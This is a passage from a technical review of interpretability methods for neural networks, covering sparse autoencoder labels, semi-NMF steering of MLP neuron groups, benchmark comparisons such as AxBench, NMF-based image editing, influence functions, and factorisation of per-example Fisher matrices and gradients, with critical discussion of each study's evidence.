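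Labels may also fit only the strongest examples. If a component is active on 2 per cent of a million tokens, an annotator who reads the top 20 has seen one in a thousand of its activations. Liu and Han found an example among the public labels for Gemma's SAE components, a component labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement". Its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 when the sentence was about a man, and 41 for a man who likes cars and football. The component seems to track gendered descriptions more than encouragement. Testing the label on weaker activations, and on similar sentences that should leave the component inactive, can reveal such errors.

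Annotators can also make errors because they see text that the model has not yet processed. Liu and Han studied a sentence that first mentions a bank with counters and vaults, "then a bank of earth". At the second "bank", GPT-2's active components still included "financial" and "investment". A person who had read the whole sentence might call this a mistake, but GPT-2 processes text from left to right and had not reached "of earth".

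A component may match only one concept because of the sparsity constraint. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) tested SAEs on vectors that a model computed from satellite images. For one data set, 88 per cent of SAE components matched at most one of 20 groups of map labels, such as water or cropland, and most matched none. The median column of the original data matched 12. But SAEs with fixed random components, in which only the encoder was trained, were just as selective. With 16 of 1,024 components active per pixel, the average component is active on only 1.6 per cent of pixels, whatever its direction, so it can hardly match many broad categories. The trained components reconstructed the data much better, leaving only an eighth as much variance unexplained. Benson and colleagues attribute the selectivity to sparsity and the better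 reconstruction to training.

Inspection and tests on new inputs can show when a component is active, but not whether later layers use it. Liu and Han also removed components and measured the effect on classifiers that identify a text's topic. However, they had trained those classifiers on the activations, so the results show which components carry information about a topic, but not whether the language model uses them to predict the next word.

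## Interventions: whether changing a component changes the output

A component that is active on text about dogs is correlated with every other pattern that such text produces, so researchers cannot tell by inspection which of them the later layers use. To test one component, they intervene by changing it while keeping the prompt fixed, then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. Any difference in the output that is not due to random sampling must come from that change.

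Researchers can remove a component to test whether the output depends on it, or add more of it to steer the model. A large addition can push activations into a range that ordinary text never produces, so steering can reveal an effect that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

### From neurons to a direction

Shafran and colleagues used steering to test components that semi-NMF had found in the MLP layers of language models. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately in two steps. If $h$ is the token's vector in the residual stream, neuron $j$ first computes its activation,

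$$a_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot h),$$

where $k_j$ holds the neuron's input weights and $\sigma$ is a function such as GELU. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $v_j$, and the layer adds these vectors to the residual stream in proportion to the activations:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_j a_jv_j .$$

Gated layers compute $a_j$ differently, but the second step is the same.

The data matrix $X$ has one row of activations $a_j$ per token. A component $d$ is therefore a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. Because the second step is linear, one unit of the component adds the vector

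$$f=\sum_j d_jv_j$$

to the residual stream. Suppose three neurons have the output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 2). The component (2, 0, 1) then adds 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The component (−2, −2, 1) adds (0, 0), because its neurons' contributions cancel. Nothing after this layer could respond to it. MLP layers usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many patterns of activity cancel like this.

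Shafran and colleagues kept the groups of neurons small by applying a sparsity step in every round of fitting, which kept only the largest $p$ per cent of each component's entries. They used $p=1$ for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and $p=5$ for GPT-2 Small, which has smaller layers. Each component therefore kept about 140 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, or about 150 of the 3,072 in a GPT-2 layer.

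The training data were only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, written by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Semi-NMF factorised the activations from these sentences into 100, 200, 300 or 400 components.

### The detection test

Before steering, Shafran and colleagues checked whether the components respond to the concepts that people would name them after. GPT-4o-mini read the inputs with the largest coefficients and described what they shared. Examples from Llama include the word "resonate" and historical documentation. It then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five on unrelated topics. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activations. They averaged these over each set of five and computed

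$$S=\log\frac{\text{average for matching sentences}}{\text{average for unrelated sentences}} .$$

With averages of 0.3 and 0.1, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1.

More than 75 per cent of the components scored above zero, but a component with no relation to its description should do this about half the time, so the average scores are more informative. With 100 components, the averages ranged from 2.99 in Llama's first layer to 0.48 in its last, and the lowest in between was 0.81, at layer 12. Using more components generally raised the scores, but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma.

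The scores were similar to or higher than those of public SAEs trained on the outputs of the same layers, and higher than those of small SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the 200 sentences. But the descriptions of the public SAE components came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, so the quality of those descriptions may explain some of the difference.

### The steering test

In the steering test, the model continued the prompt "I think that" while the researchers added a component's vector $f$. They adjusted the strength to reach each of seven target values of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal and altered next-token probabilities. They also subtracted the vector, because some components may suppress a concept. They sampled eight texts at each strength and sign, which gave 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 texts per component.

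GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and, separately, on how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. For example, ratings of 2 for the concept and 0.5 for fluency give 0.8, while their ordinary average is 1.25. The result for each component is its best from the 14 combinations of strength and sign.

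The main supervised rival was difference-in-means. It takes texts with and without a concept and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w=\operatorname{mean}(x\mid\text{concept present})-\operatorname{mean}(x\mid\text{concept absent}).$$

Shafran and colleagues used 72 generated sentences of each kind per concept. The difference $w$ contains the concept, but also anything else that is more common in the sentences about it. If most of the sentences about weddings mention churches, $w$ will steer the output partly towards churches.

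Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means performs worst in early layers because tokens there have taken in little context, so averaging over all the words in a sentence captures little about its topic.

The absolute scores were modest. Out of a possible 2, semi-NMF on Llama averaged 0.10 at layer 0, 0.27 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 23 and 0.31 at layer 31. Scores also varied widely between components, with a standard deviation of 0.32 at layer 23. Steering in the earliest layers often brought out the concept but made the text less fluent, because every later layer then processes the altered activations.

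### Weak points in the comparison

Keeping the best of 14 results inflates the scores. If a component had no effect and its 14 results differed only by chance, the best would be about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. Every method had the same number of attempts, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores, but the procedure favours methods with more variable results. Choosing the strength and sign on one set of texts and scoring the component on another would remove this inflation.

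The test is also partly circular in later layers. For components in these layers, Shafran and colleagues multiplied each vector by the model's output matrix to find the words it directly makes more or less likely. They then had the description written from those words rather than from the inputs that activate the component. Steering therefore tests whether adding the vector produces text about words it was already known to promote. This applies to all the methods, so it does not explain semi-NMF's lead, but it makes a good score in a late layer weak evidence that a component links a concept in the input to the same concept in the output.

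The comparison with SAEs does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. The researchers drew 100 components at random from each layer's dictionary in the public SAEs, which includes components for rare or obscure patterns, whereas the semi-NMF components came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. Sampling SAE components that were active on the same sentences would have been fairer.

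The small SAEs were trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF and had the same number of components, but SAEs normally train on billions of tokens. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these small SAEs and found it hard to avoid both dead components and components that were active on almost everything. Their results show that semi-NMF works better on very little data, but not which method would work better with much more.

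The test left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs at steering. One of the cited studies did not test ICA, and its version of PCA took a single direction from texts about one concept instead of factorising a whole layer's activations. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well PCA would do in this test. Liu and Han have since found ICA highly competitive with SAEs when a classifier may use only a few components to detect a concept.

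The largest factorisation in the steering test had 100 components, and none in the study had more than 500. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the method works with thousands, and suggest that the multiplicative updates may need replacing at that size.

Their own checks cover some other concerns:

- **The judge.** On 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. With so few examples, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88. A rank correlation also cannot reveal a judge that is consistently too generous.
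- **The starting point.** Random, SVD and k-means starts gave similar scores. The k-means start needed an average of 1,484 rounds to converge, against 3,325 for a random one.
- **The sparsity step.** On Llama, keeping 1 per cent of the entries gave the best steering scores at every layer tested. At layer 23, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when they kept 10 per cent. They call 1 per cent the best setting for detection too, but their figures are higher with 10 per cent at four of the six layers.

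### How blind methods compare with supervised ones

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on more concepts. They took the concepts from the labels of public SAE components, 500 for each of four layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B). For each concept they generated 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without.

Wu and colleagues' detection test is harder than the one for semi-NMF because it includes texts that use a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

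| Method | Examples of the concept used | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | With the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | With and without | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | With and without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, component chosen by label | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, component chosen by examples | With and without | 0.917 | 0.157 |
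| PCA | With the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | With and without | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Among the methods that add a direction to the activations, the SAE scored well below difference-in-means, the reverse of semi-NMF's result. The two studies used different models, prompts and concepts, so semi-NMF's scores cannot be placed in this table.

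The table also supports the distinction between detecting a concept and causing it. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. Using examples to choose the SAE component raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the components had poor labels. They matched SAE components for Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After removing rare tags and components with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose each component's steering strength by cross-validation. On several sites, the components steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

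Part of this improvement comes from easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to write about than many automatic SAE labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, so it might have improved on the tags too. But easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting in the concept rating almost closed. Jørgensen and Hansen also found texts that clearly matched the concept but that the judge rated zero.

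The semi-NMF comparison used randomly chosen SAE components. If careful selection makes as large a difference as they found, part of semi-NMF's lead may come from which SAE components were sampled.

Barez and colleagues consider semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, and note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. A follow-up from the same research group went to a larger scale with a different method. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the residual stream's activations into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre $\mu$ and ten directions of variation around it. They fitted the regions to 100 million activations and steered by moving an activation $x$ towards a centre:

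$$x\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\mu .$$

This worked better than SAE components in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high. It is not a replication of the semi-NMF result, because the method, activations and intervention all differ. For instance, with $\alpha=1$ the centre replaces the whole activation, while adding a component leaves the rest of the activation in place.

### Neuron groups for the days of the week

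Because semi-NMF components are groups of neurons, researchers can see which neurons two components share. Shafran and colleagues looked for such overlaps by factorising the components themselves. If $X\approx C_0D_0$ and $D_0\approx C_1D_1$, then

$$X\approx C_0C_1D_1 ,$$

where $D_1$ has fewer and usually broader components than $D_0$. They repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 components, then adjusted all the levels together to reduce the overall error. On sentences about dates and times, components of GPT-2 Small for individual days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into days in general.

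The components for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. To test whether these groups have different effects, Shafran and colleagues amplified them one at a time in GPT-2 Large with the prompt "I think that". They then measured the change in the logit of each day's name, the score that the model converts into a probability.

| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
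|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared core raised all seven days, by between 4.7 and 6.0.

Each day's neurons raise that day relative to every other, and they lower the other days in 40 of 42 cases. Tuesday's own gain is small, but the other days fall so much that its odds against any one of them rise at least fifteenfold.

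The exceptions involve neighbouring days. Thursday's neurons raise Wednesday slightly, and Saturday's raise Sunday. For every day except Wednesday, the other day that loses least (or gains) is next to it in the week. For Wednesday, Thursday ties with two others. This fits the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

The result for the core is harder to interpret. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rise of 5 or 6 in the logits for days makes days more likely only if the logits for other words rose less. The published figures cover only the seven days. Measuring the logits for months, numbers and unrelated nouns as well would show whether the core promotes days in particular.

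Shafran and colleagues also tested merging on a wider range of subjects, using 873 sentences about things and their parts or kinds. They factorised the activations into 500 components ("children"), then factorised those into 200 broader "parents". For each parent with at least two children, they found the ten words that each child promoted most and checked what share were among the parent's top 50. The average was 46 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma, compared with 5 and 0 per cent for parents paired with random children. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different words.

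They regard this as strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the MLP layer and is not created by the factorisation. But semi-NMF fits each parent to the neuron patterns of its children, so a parent should promote some of its children's words whether or not the model has a hierarchy. A random pairing removes this built-in similarity along with any real one. A better control would fit parents to groups of unrelated components and measure how many of those components' words the parents promote.

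### Editing images by groups of components

The interpretability company Goodfire uses NMF in a similar way, to combine the components of an SAE into units large enough for people to edit. Its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes an application built on the image generator SDXL-Turbo. One of the generator's early layers, which largely determines the picture's composition, divides the picture into 16 × 16 patches. An SAE with 10,240 components represents each patch, but hundreds of components may be active across a picture, too many to edit individually when a user only wants to move one object.

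For each picture, the application makes a table with one row per patch and one column per SAE component, and NMF reduces it to between three and eight groups. The SAE's coefficients are never negative, so the table needs no shift. In $X\approx CD$, each row of $D$ lists the SAE components in one group, and $C$ shows how strong the group is in each patch. Users can edit both tables:

- Painting or erasing an object changes entries of $C$.
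- Dragging an object moves its entries in $C$ to other patches.
- Changing what an object looks like alters a row of $D$. Reweighting a boat's components, for example, makes it less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

The application puts the edited activations back into the generator, which then finishes generating the image. The generator can do this without a text prompt, so the activations alone are enough to determine what appears and where.

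Some components have effects that depend on the surrounding image. One SAE component represents hands on a distressed face. When a user paints it onto a monkey, the monkey raises its paws to its own face. The component does not give animals human hands. In the later layers, it therefore seems to function as an action that different subjects can perform, which would have been hard to establish from the patches where it is active.

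In another Goodfire example, no single SAE component represented a whole cat's head, but NMF found a group that did. Painting with the group produced a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest component produced a different creature. This shows that the other components in the group affect the output, but not that NMF is needed to find them. Averaging the SAE coefficients over the patches that contain the head might work as well. Goodfire doesn't report that comparison or how often edits fail.

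## Factorising gradients to group training examples by what they teach

Factorising activations shows what a trained network computes, but not which training data led it to do so. Training gradients help answer that question because each one shows how training on an example would change the parameters. Most researchers use gradients to score training examples one at a time, but they can also factorise them to look for parameter changes that many examples share.

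### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out what an example contributed is to retrain the network without it and compare the two networks. Nobody can afford to do this for every example in a language model's training set, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Let $g_i$ be the gradient on training example $i$, $g_x$ the gradient on some input of interest, and $n$ the number of training examples. Removing the example should then change the loss on $x$ by about

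$$\frac1n\,g_x^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g_i .$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, and two examples have the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing by the curvature gives (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), so the example with the shorter gradient moves the parameters ten times as far. Removing either example would change its own loss by the same amount, since 10 × 0.1 and 1 × 1 are equal, although the raw gradients make the first example look far more important.

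A language model's Hessian is too large to invert, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, EK-FAC made influence functions practical for models with 50 billion parameters.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three such approximations by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the kind of relevance varied across settings.

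### Lessons that many examples share

Even an exact measure of each training example's effect can miss what the examples teach together. Suppose 200 examples teach a model to add, and any 50 of them would be enough. Removing any one example changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. Removing all 200 would destroy the skill, even though their individual effects add up to zero.

Rosser also objects that the usual methods need a query. The analyst must name a behaviour and score every document against it, so $Q$ behaviours and $N$ documents require $Q \times N$ comparisons. These methods can't find a behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. *TiKMiX* reduces the number of comparisons by adding up the gradients of a group of documents and scoring the group at once, but the analyst still has to define the groups in advance.

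### Clustering gradients

Clustering can find the groups without a query. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) grouped 10,000 next-token predictions by the similarity of their gradients. A language model with 19 million parameters made the predictions on text from the test set of the Pile, a large text collection. The researchers used only predictions with a loss below 0.1, so the model gave each correct token a probability above 90 per cent. They reasoned that if the model cannot make a prediction correctly, it has no mechanism for it that clustering could find. They also expected easy predictions to be more likely to be monogenic, meaning that they depend on a single mechanism.

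Clustering puts each example in exactly one group, which is a problem when an example teaches more than one thing. Suppose that arithmetic questions have the gradient (1, 0), questions in French have (0, 1), and arithmetic questions in French have (1, 1). With two clusters, the French arithmetic questions must join one group, and the clustering doesn't show what they share with the other. With three, they get their own group, and the clustering doesn't show what they share with either. A factorisation with the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes their gradient as one unit of each.

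Matena and Raffel (2026), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, add that restricting the data to confident, correct predictions biases the results towards simple linguistic behaviour. Their alternative, NPEFF, allows several causes per example and replaces the gradient with a matrix that covers every possible output.

### The per-example Fisher matrix

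For an input $x$, let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to output $y$, and let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the parameters. The per-example Fisher matrix is

$$F(x)=\sum_y p_y\,g_yg_y^{\mathsf T},$$

with one row and one column for every parameter. Its use is that it predicts how far the model's output distribution moves when the parameters change by a small amount $\delta$:

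$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}\bigr)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}F(x)\,\delta=\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\,(g_y\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output probabilities. Each $g_y\cdot\delta$ is the change in the log probability of one output. The average of these changes is zero to first order, because the probabilities must still add up to one, so the formula averages their squares.

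A single gradient can miss changes in a model's output probabilities. For example, a model might have three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, each with one parameter that sets its score. The gradient of the most likely output's log-probability is then (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). Raising the second output's parameter by 0.1 and lowering the third's by 0.1 is a change at right angles to this gradient, so the gradient predicts no effect. The Fisher matrix predicts a divergence of 0.0025, because probability moves from the third output to the second.

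NPEFF groups inputs for which the model's predictions depend on the same parameters. The calculation needs only the inputs and the model's own predictions, not correct answers, so the inputs need not have been in the training data. A group of them is not evidence of what taught the model its behaviour.

### A sum of rank-one matrices

NPEFF approximates each Fisher matrix by a sum of simple matrices, with one vector $d_h$ for each component:

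$$\min_{C\ge 0,\;D}\ \sum_i\Bigl\|F(x_i)-\sum_{h=1}^{k}c_{ih}\,d_hd_h^{\mathsf T}\Bigr\|^2 .$$

The matrix $d_hd_h^{\mathsf T}$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of $d_h$. If we write each matrix as one long row, we get the mixing model $X\approx CD$ again, with non-negative coefficients and each component restricted to the form $d_hd_h^{\mathsf T}$.

Multiplying by $\delta$ on both sides shows what the coefficients mean:

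$$\delta^{\mathsf T}F(x_i)\,\delta\approx\sum_h c_{ih}\,(d_h\cdot\delta)^2 .$$

The entry $c_{ih}$ of $C$ measures how sensitive the output for input $i$ is to a parameter change along $d_h$. Sensitivity cannot be negative, so the non-negativity constraint on $C$ is better justified here than for most activations.

The rank-one restriction also removes the ambiguity that makes semi-NMF unidentifiable. A mixture of $d_1d_1^{\mathsf T}$ and $d_2d_2^{\mathsf T}$ has rank two unless the vectors are parallel, so it cannot be a component. If the fit is exact and both the vectors $d_h$ and the columns of $C$ are linearly independent, no other set of $k$ components fits. Real fits, however, are far from exact. With 512 components, Matena and Raffel left about 40 per cent of the squared entries unexplained on the two tasks where they measured the error.

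### Computing the components

For a model with 360 million parameters, each Fisher matrix has about 130 quadrillion entries, so NPEFF never constructs one in full. It stores a much smaller matrix $G$, which has one row $\sqrt{p_y}\,g_y$ for each possible output $y$ and satisfies $F=G^{\mathsf T}G$. When there are many possible outputs, NPEFF replaces these rows with a few random combinations of them.

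Random projection then shortens each row from hundreds of millions of numbers to 8,192 or 16,192. Each new number is a sum of randomly chosen entries with random signs. These sums approximately preserve the dot products between rows. The algorithm uses only these dot products, so it should find roughly the same coefficients as it would without projection.

The fitting algorithm alternates between two updates, as NMF does. It improves $D$ by gradient descent and updates the coefficients by

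$$c_{ih}\leftarrow c_{ih}\,\frac{d_h^{\mathsf T}F(x_i)\,d_h}{\sum_g c_{ig}\,(d_g\cdot d_h)^2} .$$

The numerator is the output's actual sensitivity along $d_h$, and the denominator is the sensitivity that the current factorisation predicts. For the first 1,000 steps, NPEFF updates only the components, because badly fitting components would drive the coefficients to zero, where they would stay. Matena and Raffel also scale all the Fisher matrices to the same size, because a few unusual inputs would otherwise dominate the error.

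The resulting vectors $d_h$ are in the projected space, so an analyst who wants to change the model must first find the corresponding parameters. Many different parameter vectors $u$ have the same projection. Matena and Raffel look for a sparse one by minimising

$$\|u\|_1+\frac{1}{2\mu}\|Pu-d_h\|^2,$$

where $P$ is the projection and $\mu$ sets the balance between sparsity and fit. This is the L1 penalty of sparse dictionary learning, applied to parameters. It can recover the right direction only if a component involves few parameters. Matena and Raffel expect that it does, since many of a network's parameters consistently have insignificant gradients.

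### Whether people can name the components

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks. In SST2, the model classifies phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. Yahoo Answers Topics has 10 subject labels for questions, and CLINC150 has 151 labels for requests to a digital assistant. TriviaQA has trivia questions with open answers. Matena and Raffel used between 23,700 and 133,838 inputs per task and 512 or 2,048 components.

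For two of the tasks, people judged whether groups of five inputs had a common theme. Half of the groups were the top five inputs for a component and half were random. Two people judged each group.

| Task | Components with a theme (%) | Random groups with a theme (%) | Agreement between raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers Topics | 78 | 3 | 89 |
| TriviaQA | 90 | 1 | 93 |

A language model, Gemini 3, found themes in 96 and 88 per cent of the components and in none of the random groups.

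Random groups are an easy control to beat. One NPEFF component's top five inputs were all versions of "What is a black hole?", and another's all asked which London Underground line serves a particular station. A simple search for similar wording would also produce groups with an obvious theme. Comparing NPEFF's groups with that search's groups would show how much the model's gradients add.

Case studies show how well a description fits a component. One SST2 component seemed to represent praise for a person's work on a film. Its average coefficient on its top 128 reviews was 0.192. The average fell to 0.014 when a language model rewrote those reviews to be negative, and to 0.094 when the model removed the names. These drops support the description, but Matena and Raffel also wrote new reviews that praised directors and actors, some by name, and the component's coefficient on several of these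 was zero.

A component for questions of the form "What is your favorite …?" depended more on the word "favorite" than on the meaning of the question. Its average coefficient was 0.259 on the original questions, 0.196 when "least favorite" replaced "favorite", and 0.109 when "preferred" replaced it.

### Comparison with clustering, SAEs and the SVD

To find out whether an input has several causes, Matena and Raffel compared the model's predictions with the correct labels. They counted a component as tuned to a prediction if the model made the same prediction for all of the component's top 16 inputs. Components whose top inputs all have the same correct label but different predictions are more informative. They track the correct label even where something else in the model leads to a different prediction, so these inputs must have more than one cause.

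The comparison included G-NPEFF, which runs the same factorisation on the gradient for the predicted answer alone. The table gives the percentage of components of each kind.

| Method | SST2: same prediction | SST2: same label only | Yahoo: same prediction | Yahoo: same label only | CLINC150: same prediction | CLINC150: same label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 69.1 | 15.0 | 35.7 | 1.9 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
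| G-NPEFF | 69.5 | 14.6 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Top-k SAE | 10.2 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| SVD of gradients | 19.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| SVD of activations | 11.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Clustering the gradients mostly sorts inputs by the model's answer, which an analyst could do without gradients. NPEFF and G-NPEFF are similar on SST2 because there are only two possible answers. The gradients for the two log probabilities therefore always point in opposite directions, and the Fisher matrix contains the same information as either gradient. With 151 answers, the gradient for the predicted answer misses most of what affects the others, and the share of components tuned only to the label falls from 20.5 to 1.8 per cent.

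NPEFF's advantage over SAEs is less certain. On Yahoo Answers, the figures are 1.9 per cent for NPEFF and 1.0 per cent for SAEs, or about 39 and 20 components. The SAEs were also trained on much less varied data than usual, with one activation vector per input, taken from the last token, and about 3,500 passes over the 60,000 SST2 inputs. Matena and Raffel's more general explanation for the gap is that activations contain a lot of information that does not affect the prediction.

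### Changing the parameters along a component

If a component represents parameters that certain inputs depend on, changing those parameters should affect the model's predictions for those inputs more than for others. Matena and Raffel tested this on 128 random components per task (32 for CLINC150). They removed most of each component's overlap with the others, recovered its direction in parameter space, and moved the model's parameters along it. They then divided the average change in predictions for the component's top 16 inputs by the average change for random inputs.

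| Method | SST2 | Yahoo | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

A ratio of 16.5 means that the top inputs changed 16.5 times as much. Their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller on average than those of random inputs, so fragility alone doesn't explain the difference. The ratios show that the recovered directions affect the right inputs, so the projection and its reversal worked.

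The ratios are weaker evidence that the components are real mechanisms. NPEFF fits $d_h$ to the sensitivities of these inputs, and the top inputs are those with the largest fitted sensitivity along $d_h$, so a high ratio on them is partly a result of the fit. Inputs that NPEFF had not seen would be a fairer test. The ratios are also no higher for the method that best captures multiple causes, since G-NPEFF scored at least as high as NPEFF on every task.

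### Stability across seeds

Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF with five random seeds, paired up the components of different runs and averaged their cosine similarities.

| Components | SST2: coefficients | SST2: directions | CLINC150: coefficients | CLINC150: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The directions were fairly stable, but with 512 components on SST2, different runs ranked the inputs quite differently. Matena and Raffel suggest that a simple task has few major factors, so a large factorisation also includes minor, noisy ones. Their figures are averages, so we can't tell from them whether most components changed a little or a few changed completely.

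The results of the parameter tests also varied with the seed. On CLINC150, the ratio ranged from 9.4 to 21.6, so the gap between NPEFF's 12.5 and clustering's 10.4 may be due to chance. On SST2, the lowest of the five ratios was 13.2, far above clustering's 3.8.

Like SAE features, components also split as their number grew. The error on held-out inputs kept falling up to 2,048 components, the largest number tested, so there was no obvious number of components to choose based on that error.

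### In-context learning

Language models often do better at a task when the prompt includes a few solved examples, which is called in-context learning. SmolLM2 classified 63.8 per cent of the SST2 phrases correctly without examples and 91.6 per cent with the best of 50 random sets of six examples. It may have learned something about sentiment from the examples, or it may have already known how to judge sentiment and learned only what the task was.

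Matena and Raffel tested this with components from the model without examples. They labelled a component "positive" if at least 75 per cent of its top 16 inputs were truly positive, and used the same rule for "negative". They then classified each phrase by comparing the sum of its coefficients for the positive components with the sum for the negative ones. These classifications were correct for 88.7 per cent of phrases and matched those of the six-example model for 89.0 per cent. They conclude that much of the gain came from reweighting behaviours the model already had.

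The accuracy shows that the model distinguished positive from negative phrases before it saw any examples. It is less clear whether the six examples worked by the same reweighting. The voting rule used the correct labels of up to 8,192 top inputs (16 for each of 512 components), so it used far more information about the task than the prompt contained. Two classifiers with accuracies of 88.7 and 91.6 per cent would also agree 82 per cent of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The other 7 points of agreement could arise because both tend to misclassify the same phrases.

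The main practical obstacle is the time it takes to compute the Fisher matrices. On one graphics processor, each took between half a second and 8 seconds, compared with about a hundredth of a second or less for activations. Computing the matrices for the 100,000 Yahoo questions would take about four days, even though the model is small. The factorisation took just over three hours.

### Gradient Atoms

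Rosser's method, Gradient Atoms, instead factorises ordinary gradients, which take less compute. The gradients come from the fine-tuning documents, so the method can be used to study what the training data taught the model. The set-up described earlier had 5,000 documents, 2.2 million trainable parameters and 500 components.

Before factorising, Rosser corrects the gradients for curvature. EK-FAC gives a set of directions $q_j$ for each of the model's 136 trainable modules, with a curvature $\lambda_j$ for each direction. The method keeps the 50 directions with the highest curvature in each module, which gives 6,800 columns, and computes

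$$\hat g_{ij}=\frac{q_j\cdot g_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_j+\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The dot product of two corrected gradients is then

$$\hat g_a\cdot\hat g_b=\sum_j\frac{(q_j\cdot g_a)(q_j\cdot g_b)}{\lambda_j+\epsilon},$$

which approximates $g_a^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g_b$, the influence formula without the factor $1/n$. Two documents thus have similar rows when each would have a strong influence on the other. The price is that the table omits anything the documents teach along directions of lower curvature.

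Rosser scales each row to length one and applies sparse dictionary learning. With the sparsity penalty set to 0.01, a typical component was active on about 2,500 documents, half of the data. At 0.1, the value Rosser used, it was active on about 100, and at 1 every coefficient was zero.

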